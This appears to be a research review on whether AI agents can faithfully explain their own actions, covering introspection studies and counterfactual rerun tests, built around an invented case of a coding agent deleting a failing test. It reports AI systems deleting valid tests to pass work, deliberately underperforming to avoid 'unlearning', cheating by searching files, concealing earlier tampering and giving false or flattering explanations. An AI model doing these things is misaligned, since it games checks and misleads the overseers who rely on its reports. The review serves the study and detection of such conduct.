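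The system prompt in these transcripts told the model that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission, so what looks like deliberate deception may partly be the model doing what it was told. The same instruction may have applied in the main experiment, since one of the disclosures quoted in the results also refers to a private section that the user can't see. Disclosure rates might be higher without it.

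The reply also depended on where the instruction appeared. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list of important presidents. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model correctly replied that the user had asked for this. When it was in the system prompt or the reasoning trace, the model invented a historical reason, such as a focus on presidents who had changed the country's borders. In this example, the model disclosed the instruction only when the user could already see it in their own message.

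Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's activations while it gave its explanations with directions that other researchers associate with sycophancy, evil and dishonesty. They found correlations of up to 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty, which they take as a sign that the false explanations follow a systematic pattern. This evidence is weak because those figures are the highest among 50 requests. Without the same measurement for truthful explanations, the researchers also can't tell whether the pattern is specific to false ones. A polite reply to a challenging question might look sycophantic even if it were true.

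### Should a model recognise inserted text as an influence?

It is reasonable to expect the models to disclose the reason, because it was in their input in plain language and they continued from it. Anyone reading the transcript would have pointed to that sentence immediately, and the models didn't need any insight into their own workings to do the same. They therefore failed to report the reason, which is different from lacking self-knowledge.

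But the models didn't write the inserted sentence, so a model might accurately reply that its reasoning contained a strange instruction it doesn't recognise as its own. Hao and colleagues might not have counted that reply as disclosure, because they required a reply to give the inserted reason and attribute it to the model's own reasoning or decision. They acknowledge that these criteria are strict and that they might have found more disclosure with a looser standard.

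A more serious difficulty is that each insertion contained both an instruction to leave the item out and a reason to do so. The instruction may have caused most of the omissions. Qwen3-235B left the item out about as often when the reason expressed hatred of humans as when it sounded reasonable. This fits the earlier experiments in which plans affected actions more than the reasons given for them. If the reason made no difference, "I left Einstein out because I hate humans" would be a rationalisation, and the most faithful answer would be "my reasoning told me to leave him out". Inserting the instruction alone would show how much the reasons mattered.

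This objection doesn't justify the explanations the models gave, because those mentioned neither the instruction nor the reason. But it does mean the disclosure rate is not quite a measure of faithfulness. The experiment also used short lists and a single follow-up question, whereas coding agents work from much longer transcripts. Still, the models often failed to report a reason even when it was in their context. An engineer should therefore not assume that an agent's answer reflects its earlier reasoning just because the harness has kept that reasoning.

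### Adding by one method and explaining another

Sometimes the transcript contains no reasoning to report, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and answered 95 without writing any steps. Anthropic examined the model's activations during the addition and summarises the results in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

Inside the model, the calculation followed at least two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum. The other worked out the last digit, using what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

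The researchers also tested whether the last-digit path affected what the model wrote. In a different text, the model used the same rule to predict the year 1995. When they replaced the activations for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, so the path did affect its output.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to develop its own way of adding during training. On this view, the explanation came from general knowledge and not from the activations of the actual calculation, even though those were still available when the model wrote it.

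The method captures only part of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so the researchers might have missed that the model also did something closer to carrying. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represented numbers as points on a helix and added them by a kind of rotation. The two studies describe addition differently, but neither found the school method.

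A user would reasonably take the model's statement that it had carried the 1 as a report of what it did. The statement could also be defended as a correct demonstration that 36 and 59 make 95, which is often what teachers want when they ask how a pupil got an answer. Questions to coding agents can be ambiguous in the same way. "Why did you delete the test?" can be a request to justify the deletion or to identify its cause, and an agent that justifies it well may not have identified the cause.

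### People also explain causes they did not observe

Psychologists have had similar doubts about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments and compared what influenced people's judgements or behaviour with what people said had influenced them. They concluded that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. Instead, people judge which causes seem plausible, using theories they already hold about why someone would act that way. Their reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but otherwise tend to be wrong.

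In one of the experiments, Bem and McConnell had participants write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely tended to shift towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had been the same all along. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

Later experiments on choice blindness resemble an agent's after-the-fact answer even more closely. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments in which participants saw pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. In the first study, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they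 didn't notice, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Johansson and colleagues then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. In the earlier study, the two kinds of explanation were also equally specific, emotional and confident. If people's true and false explanations are this hard to tell apart, a user is unlikely to recognise an agent's false explanation by its confidence or detail.

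Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, models can also give a plausible cause in place of the real one. The models in Thought Injection disclosed plausible reasons more often than extreme ones. A situation like the card trick can arise in a coding tool when a user switches models partway through a conversation and then asks the new model to explain what the old one did.

The comparison doesn't hold for memory, however, because the participants could no longer see the photograph they had chosen and so couldn't compare it with the one they were given. An agent with a complete transcript can reread everything it did and wrote. It should therefore do better than the participants, which makes the non-disclosure in Thought Injection harder to excuse. But when people guess why they preferred a face, they at least rely on ideas about people. A model relies largely on the same ideas, even though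 it may work quite differently from a person, as the addition example shows.

Models are also much easier to test than people. Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing people's reports with the predictions of observers who had only read a description of the situation. If the people who acted were no more accurate than the observers, there would be little reason to think they had special access to their own minds. Debate over such tests stalled, partly because researchers couldn't separate everything that influenced the reports. Critics also disputed the statistics, and a reanalysis of one study found evidence that people did have some access.

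With a language model, researchers can give an observer exactly the same text that the model had, and they can rerun the model with one detail changed to find out what influenced it. The agent's explanation then has to be more accurate than the observer's to show that the agent knows something about itself that isn't in the transcript.

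## Can a model know causes that its transcript does not show?

If an agent can use information in its activations to explain an action, it has privileged access to the cause. Its explanation is then better evidence than one from another model that has read the same transcript.

### How to test for privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test that compares two models. The first trains on examples of its own behaviour, and the second trains on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predict what the first model will do in new cases:

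advantage = (accuracy of model 1 in predicting model 1) − (accuracy of model 2 in predicting model 1)

If a prediction can draw only on the examples and the question, the advantage should be about zero. The researchers also swap the roles, since a more capable model could win one comparison just by being better at the task. The same test works for explanations if an experiment can show which model named the right cause.

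Beating chance is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent deletes a test that keeps failing in 80% of runs. It can predict its own behaviour with 80% accuracy by always answering "I'd delete it", and any other model that has noticed the pattern can predict it equally well. Binder and colleagues therefore also compare each model with a strategy of always guessing the most common answer.

A model can beat that strategy too by using clues in the text, without any special access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their sampling is. They did no better than other models judging the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the answers followed the style of the writing. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting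 was.

A system with no access to a model's activations can sometimes predict them as well as the model itself can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was given sentences labelled according to its own activations and then predicted the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier that used only the unprocessed input words did as well or better. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

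### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on tasks it had not trained on. In one kind of question, the model read the start of a sentence and predicted the second character of the text it would write next. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Extra training examples did not close the gap.

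The predictions also shifted with changes in behaviour. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predictions. Where this training changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

This is good evidence of privileged access, but only to a kind of fact that users rarely need. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out the answer it would give and then reports the requested detail. A model could do this without knowing why it would give that answer. The explanation also fits the models' failures with long responses. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the models did no better than always guessing the most common name, and a coding run is usually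 much longer than a story.

One of the tests was closer to a question about causes, because the models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting how this pressure would affect it.

GPT-4o also needed training to predict itself. Before training, its accuracy was 32.6%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. A coding agent without this training may therefore be unable to use whatever privileged access it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, allows for this by defining privileged access as something a model has "under appropriate elicitation".

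### Reporting how much each factor counted

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the factors behind their choices. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences of known strength by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary buyers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each buyer had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The buyer always chose the option with the higher score:

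score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

where *a* is an attribute's value on a common scale and *w* is its weight. The models saw 50 choices per buyer but never the weights. The researchers estimated the weights the models had learned from their choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the buyers' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat can't explain the result. An engineer would like a similar report on the billing run, for example that the comment counted for a lot and the deadline for a little.

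Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the buyers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted, such as their assumptions about which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers did not test whether the gain extended to other kinds of choices.

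The researchers don't claim that the models introspected, since training on the choices may also have taught the models matching descriptions of those choices. The study also doesn't compare the models' reports with an outside model's estimates, which would be needed to show privileged access. An outside model could estimate Macbeth's weights from the same 50 choices, and it might guess Jean Valjean's taste in cereal about as well as GPT-4o does. The results therefore show that models can report the weights fairly accurately, but not that they know them better than an outsider would.

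### Detecting a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could report a concept planted in its activations, where someone reading the transcript couldn't see it. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say it noticed a thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own output.

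With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the model may have made up other details, such as its description of how the thought felt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of its 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

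Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it did something. Lindsey made Opus 4.1 begin a reply with the unrelated word "bread" and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. An after-the-fact answer can therefore depend on earlier activations as well as on the transcript. The model was still wrong to accept the word as intentional, because Lindsey had inserted it in both cases.

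Several studies in 2026 found the basic effect in openly available models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing the activations behind one Gemma model's refusals of requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from zero to 7.3%. Models may learn to deny having thoughts, which could hide some of what they can detect. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that including a document about introspection in the prompt reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

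It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could notice that something unusual had happened without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the planted concept. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still couldn't distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected concept when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

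A general sense that something is odd would help little in the billing case. A deadline in a user's request is ordinary, so the agent would have nothing odd to notice, even if the deadline strongly influenced it.

### When another model's account is just as good

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the broadest evidence against privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, on behaviors such as lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The models then predicted their own rates, and Blandfort and Pawar compared these predictions with several others that didn't depend on self-knowledge.

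| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself with only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
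| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Giving the models a record of their own past behaviour didn't reveal any special knowledge either, because a separate model that read the same record made better predictions (a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19). The newest models in the study were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones.

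Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. When the models had only a description of the situation, they predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An agent's assurance that it would never delete a valid test is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a single answer when it responds to a prompt, so it could learn to report something about that answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model does something across many situations. The study is therefore weaker evidence about single events ("Why did you delete this test?") than about rates ("How often do you delete failing tests?"). In the tests with long tasks, the models also saw only the start of each task, which would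 make prediction hard for anyone.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of a different family did, even when that model was stronger. Access to a reasoning trace could account for some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also showed the advantage. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who asks an agent for its reasons, but it doesn't establish that the explanations named the right causes, because an explanation can also help with prediction by revealing a model's general habits.

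### Training a model to explain itself

Several groups have trained models to give explanations that agree with experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints, then removed the hints and recorded how its answers changed. They then trained it to reproduce these results when asked what would happen without the hint. The training used only examples of the right explanation, with no reward for honesty or for sounding convincing.

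On new questions, the trained Qwen gave exactly the right explanation 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same facts about Qwen and 8.9% for the untrained Qwen. The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it actually changed the answer in about half. Qwen also predicted the effects of replacing some of its activations better than Llama did, scoring 64.0% to Llama's 54.1%.

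The advantage may partly reflect similarity between models. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe what parts of Llama 3.1 8B's activations represented, the closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for similarity between models' internal predictions, which Binder and colleagues did not do. The trained models handled new questions and new activations, but Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of task, so their results don't show that learning one kind of explanation helps with another.

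Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour changed, and the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. The models' predictions improved mainly on the kind of question used in training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, reduced this problem by training Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour while penalising it for drifting from that behaviour. The model still drifted a little, so some of the explanations it was trained to give no longer matched what it did. In those cases, the explanations it gave matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched its original behaviour better.

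*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation alone can't show whether the model based it on whatever produced the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced activations at many places in the model and measured the effects on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is some of the strongest evidence that a trained explanation can draw on the same activations as the behaviour it explains.

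However, these models only answered questions about a cause the researchers had already named. The engineer in the billing case would have to suspect the deadline before asking whether removing it would have saved the test. *Would this change your answer?* trained models on edits to ordinary prompts and found that the gains carried over to hint questions, but training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

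Models can sometimes report habits they learned in training. Plunkett and colleagues describe earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could then report being risk-seeking, although nothing in the conversation suggested it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a more general method, in which researchers gave many copies of a model different known behaviours, trained one small add-on to make each copy describe its own, and then tested the add-on with copies not used in its training. A similar tool might one day reveal a coding agent's habit of removing whatever stops the tests from passing.

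### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI published a different approach, called "confessions", in December 2025. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. If one reward covered both, a model that admitted taking a shortcut might lose the reward it had gained from it. Models trained this way rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

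The billing user could have learned from a confession like this that the agent deleted a test it couldn't fix. It is doubtful that the agent would also have given the right cause, because training can only reward what a grader can check, and the action log doesn't show whether the deadline influenced the deletion.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes, and according to *Split Personality Training*, they then also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives. To find out why, the researchers used questions that a model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the broader gain in honesty disappeared when they trained the model to call that answer a mistake, but much of it remained when they trained the model to stand by the answer, which it apparently believed. Honesty training may therefore teach a model to report what it already believes,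 in which case it won't help when the model is wrong about its own motives.

### What a developer needs from a self-report

If a trained agent correctly gives the deadline as the reason for its action, it may have detected the deadline's effect in its own activations or inferred it by reading the transcript carefully. It may also have learned a theory of how models like it behave, including that they cut corners when time is short.

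For most failures, a developer can start by reading the transcript carefully. This doesn't require the agent, since outside readers with the full record answered factual questions almost as well as the agents themselves in CTXGAP. A theory of how models behave can suggest causes that the transcript doesn't mention, such as a habit from training. But it suggests the same causes for every similar run, and another model can supply it with less risk of flattery.

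Of the three, only a readout could reveal which of several plausible causes mattered in this particular run, so it alone gives a developer a reason to ask this agent instead of another model. None of these experiments tested whether a coding agent can give a readout of its own run. A developer would need a readout most when the run can't be repeated, perhaps because the vendor has withdrawn the model. If the agent is still available, the developer can rerun it many times without the deadline to see whether its behavior changes.

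## How can a stated reason be tested?

A stated reason can be tested by rerunning the agent with one supposed cause changed, which is called a counterfactual test. Reading more transcripts is a poor substitute, because a factor can appear in many runs without influencing any of them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a collection of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content reached the agent through a response from a service it had called, but 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified used the same route. The first figure is therefore little evidence that this route is especially dangerous.

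### From a stated reason to a test

The test has five steps:

1. Turn the reason into a prediction. If the agent deleted the billing test because a comment called the rules old, it should delete the test less often when the comment is missing.
2. Make a copy of the task that differs from the original only in that factor.
3. Choose a yes-or-no question to ask about every run, such as "Did the agent delete or disable the failing test?", and don't change it later.
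4. Run the original and the edited version many times, with the same model, settings and tools.
5. Compare how often the answer is yes.

The original needs rerunning too, because the recorded run is a biased sample. The user asked about it only because the agent deleted a test, and the same agent might usually do something else. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a similar control to score models that diagnose failed agent runs. The diagnosing model picks one step and proposes a different action. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from its original one, and the score is

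causal repair = (success rate after the new action) − (success rate after the original action)

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the new action and in one of five after the original, the score is the difference, 60 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the diagnosis would get credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. A high score shows only that the new action fixes the run. Canale and Soulis note that the failure may have begun at a different step from the one replaced.

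The engineer also has to choose where the reruns start. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps a run fixed up to one decision, edits only the text the model sees at that point, and samples the decision repeatedly with both the original and the edited text. This takes little compute, and unrelated differences later in the run can't obscure the result. But everything the agent wrote earlier stays in the transcript. If the deadline had already led the agent to write that time was short, deleting the deadline from the request would leave some of its influence behind. To measure the deadline's total effect, the engineer has to restart from a point before it could influence anything, which in the billing case is the beginning.

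### The deleted test in numbers

Suppose the engineer runs three versions of the billing task from the beginning, 30 times each, on fresh copies of the code. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured over *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

The counts below are invented.

| Version | Runs with a deletion | Rate | Fall from the original | Rough 95% interval for the fall |
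|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 30 | 60% | | |
| Without the "obsolete" comment | 17 of 30 | 57% | 3 points | −22 to 28 points |
| Without the deadline | 4 of 30 | 13% | 47 points | 25 to 68 points |

The deadline clearly contributed to the deletions, because the whole interval for its effect is above zero. The comment had no detectable effect. The agent's answer that the test was obsolete is incomplete at best, because it leaves out the deadline, which was the more important factor. The answer may also be a rationalisation, but 30 runs per version are too few to establish that, because the comment could still account for as much as 28 points. Narrowing the comment's interval to 5 points either side would take about 750 runs of each version.

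The agent also deleted the test in four runs without a deadline, so something else can lead to a deletion, such as the failed repairs or a habit from training.

These are rates, but the user asked about one run. If a deadline never makes deletion less likely, then about (18 − 4)/18 = 78% of the deletions in the original version would not have happened without the deadline. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the deadline caused the deletion the user saw.

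Removing the comment also takes away only one possible reason for the agent to think the test was obsolete, since it might have inferred the same thing from the test's name. The engineer could instead replace the comment with "current rounding rules, still in force". If the agent read the new comment and still deleted the test just as often, "obsolete" would be much harder to defend as the reason.

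### One reason, several edits

*Why did my model do that?* describes a similar investigation of an agent running Kimi K2.5. The agent had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar, and found in the company's files that its main customer was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the agent disclosed this to the investors.

The researchers asked the agent to justify its edits to the email. In the runs where it disclosed the problem, it cited protecting investors 100% of the time, legal compliance 97% and ethical concerns 84%. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced disclosure from 65% to 35%, while stating that investors faced no risk reduced it only to 54%. Protecting investors therefore seemed to influence the agent less than ethical concerns did, even though the agent cited it more often.

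A different edit gave more support to the agent's stated reason. When the researchers changed only who would receive the email, the disclosure rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. It was higher for people about to make a financial decision than for a reporter (29%) or a regulator (23%). Protecting the recipient therefore did seem to influence the agent, although the edit about investor risk had little effect. One edit that has little effect is weak evidence against a stated reason if other edits could test the same reason.

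### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit can easily change more than one thing. If the billing request contains the sentence "All tests must pass by five o'clock", deleting the sentence removes both the deadline and the requirement that all tests pass. A better edit would remove only "by five o'clock".

Changing the tone of a task can have the same problem. In another experiment in *Why did my model do that?*, an agent asked to guess a secret number cheated by looking through the files. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the agent also more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick in its reasoning, which probably encouraged cheating. The fall may therefore understate the effect of the evaluation framing.

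*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how to control for side effects of an edit, using a model that decides whether to intervene. Cutting the model's reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the effect came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the reasoning brought decisions closer to the originals than filler did, which is better evidence that the content mattered. In the billing case, the engineer could replace the deadline with an irrelevant remark of similar length.

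An edit can also fail to change how the model interprets the prompt. *Why did my model do that?* tested DeepSeek R1 on a maths exam after it had read that a score above 50% would lead to its "unlearning". R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about what the user wanted, so the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often after noting the new sentence and finding reasons not to follow it. More thorough edits reduced the rate to 4.2%. An engineer who stopped after the first edit might have wrongly attributed the remaining underperformance to a desire to survive.

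Editing a model's reasoning by hand can understate how much that reasoning influences what the model does, as the blackmail experiment showed. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend resampling. The model writes many continuations from the same point (100 per sentence in their main experiment), and the researchers keep those with the desired content.

### Causes that hide each other

One cause can hide another, as with the comment and the deadline described earlier. In the funding email experiment, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. The country did affect disclosure, but stronger reasons had hidden its effect.

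The engineer can check for this by also running the agent with both the comment and the deadline removed. Suppose it then deletes the test in one of 30 runs. Removing the comment prevents one deletion when the deadline is present (18 to 17) and three when it is absent (4 to 1), an average of two. Removing the deadline prevents 14 deletions when the comment is present and 16 when it is absent, an average of 15. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to 17, the total fall in deletions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them to divide responsibility between the steps of an agent's run, but validates the method only on synthetic examples. The number of combinations to run grows quickly as more factors are added.

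Earlier misbehaviour can also hide the cause of an action. In another scenario from *Why did my model do that?*, a model found a note from a "previous instance" of itself, which had secretly made an exam easier to keep the model from being used for weapons. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4%. R1 often reasoned that it should be consistent with its earlier self.

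This affects where to restart. If the billing agent had already deleted one test, it might delete the next for consistency, even after the engineer removed the deadline that prompted the first deletion. The engineer can restart before the first deletion, or keep that deletion in the transcript and attribute it to someone else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the second option a provenance swap. They cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning.

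### Environments that don't restart cleanly

A coding agent changes files, databases and running programs, so a fair rerun has to restore these as well as the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an agent benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the benchmark in 24 states, restored each one, and let a fixed script continue in place of a model. Although the saved copies were identical, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

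The copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Saving this position removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because they all agreed. None of the differences changed the final score, and the experiment didn't test whether they would affect a model's behaviour.

An engineer comparing how often a behaviour occurs doesn't need every run to repeat exactly, but restoring the environment must not change how likely the behaviour is. Canale and Soulis check their restorations by repeating every recorded action and confirming that every response matches exactly. They can do this because their simulated office contains no randomness. A live web service or a deleted production database may be impossible to restore. In that case, the engineer can give the model the recorded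 tool results and sample only its next command, without executing it.

### Behaviour that rarely happens

If an agent deletes a valid test in 1% of runs, 30 runs have a 74% chance of containing no deletions. Showing with 95% confidence that an edit has brought the rate below 1% takes about 300 runs with no deletions. Starting each run just before the point where a deletion occurred can make deletions more common, so the test needs fewer runs, but the result then applies only to runs that have reached that point.

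Testing many edits makes it more likely that one will appear to matter by chance. If an engineer tests 15 factors that have no effect, there is about a 54% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. Repeating the most promising edit with fresh runs helps guard against this.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

A good explanation should help someone predict the results of such tests, a standard researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions.

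An explanation can be scored on two measures. Precision is the share of related questions on which the model's answer matches what people infer from the explanation. Generality is higher when those questions are more varied. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of only about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. These models are old, but the results also support the earlier point about plausible reasons, because precision did not correlate with how correct and logical people found an explanation.

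Precision can give an explanation too much credit, because a reader might have guessed the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a model make each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

uplift = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it)

In the billing case, a reader given the explanation "the test was obsolete" would predict that removing the comment prevents most deletions. The invented results contradict that prediction, so the explanation would probably have negative uplift.

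Developers can also train models to meet this standard. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers to altered questions. In one example, the trained model argued for "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion and answered "no", so a reader could tell that it would have answered "yes" without that opinion. The method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

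### CHIVE, an automated investigator

Writing and running these tests by hand is slow. Karvonen and colleagues automated the work with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), described in *Would this change your answer?*. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of a large set of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
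2. **Screen.** An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

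A complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study. In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained a short animation program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1`, then adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator tested several possible causes.

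| Version of the function | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with parameters `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the surrounding program | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |

Renaming both parameters reduced the errors from 26 of 30 responses to one, so the misleading names were the main cause, rather than the surrounding program. Most of the errors required both names, since renaming either one alone lowered the 87% error rate by 70 or 80 points. Those two reductions add up to far more than 87 points, so the measured effect of changing one factor can't be treated as the share of errors that factor caused.

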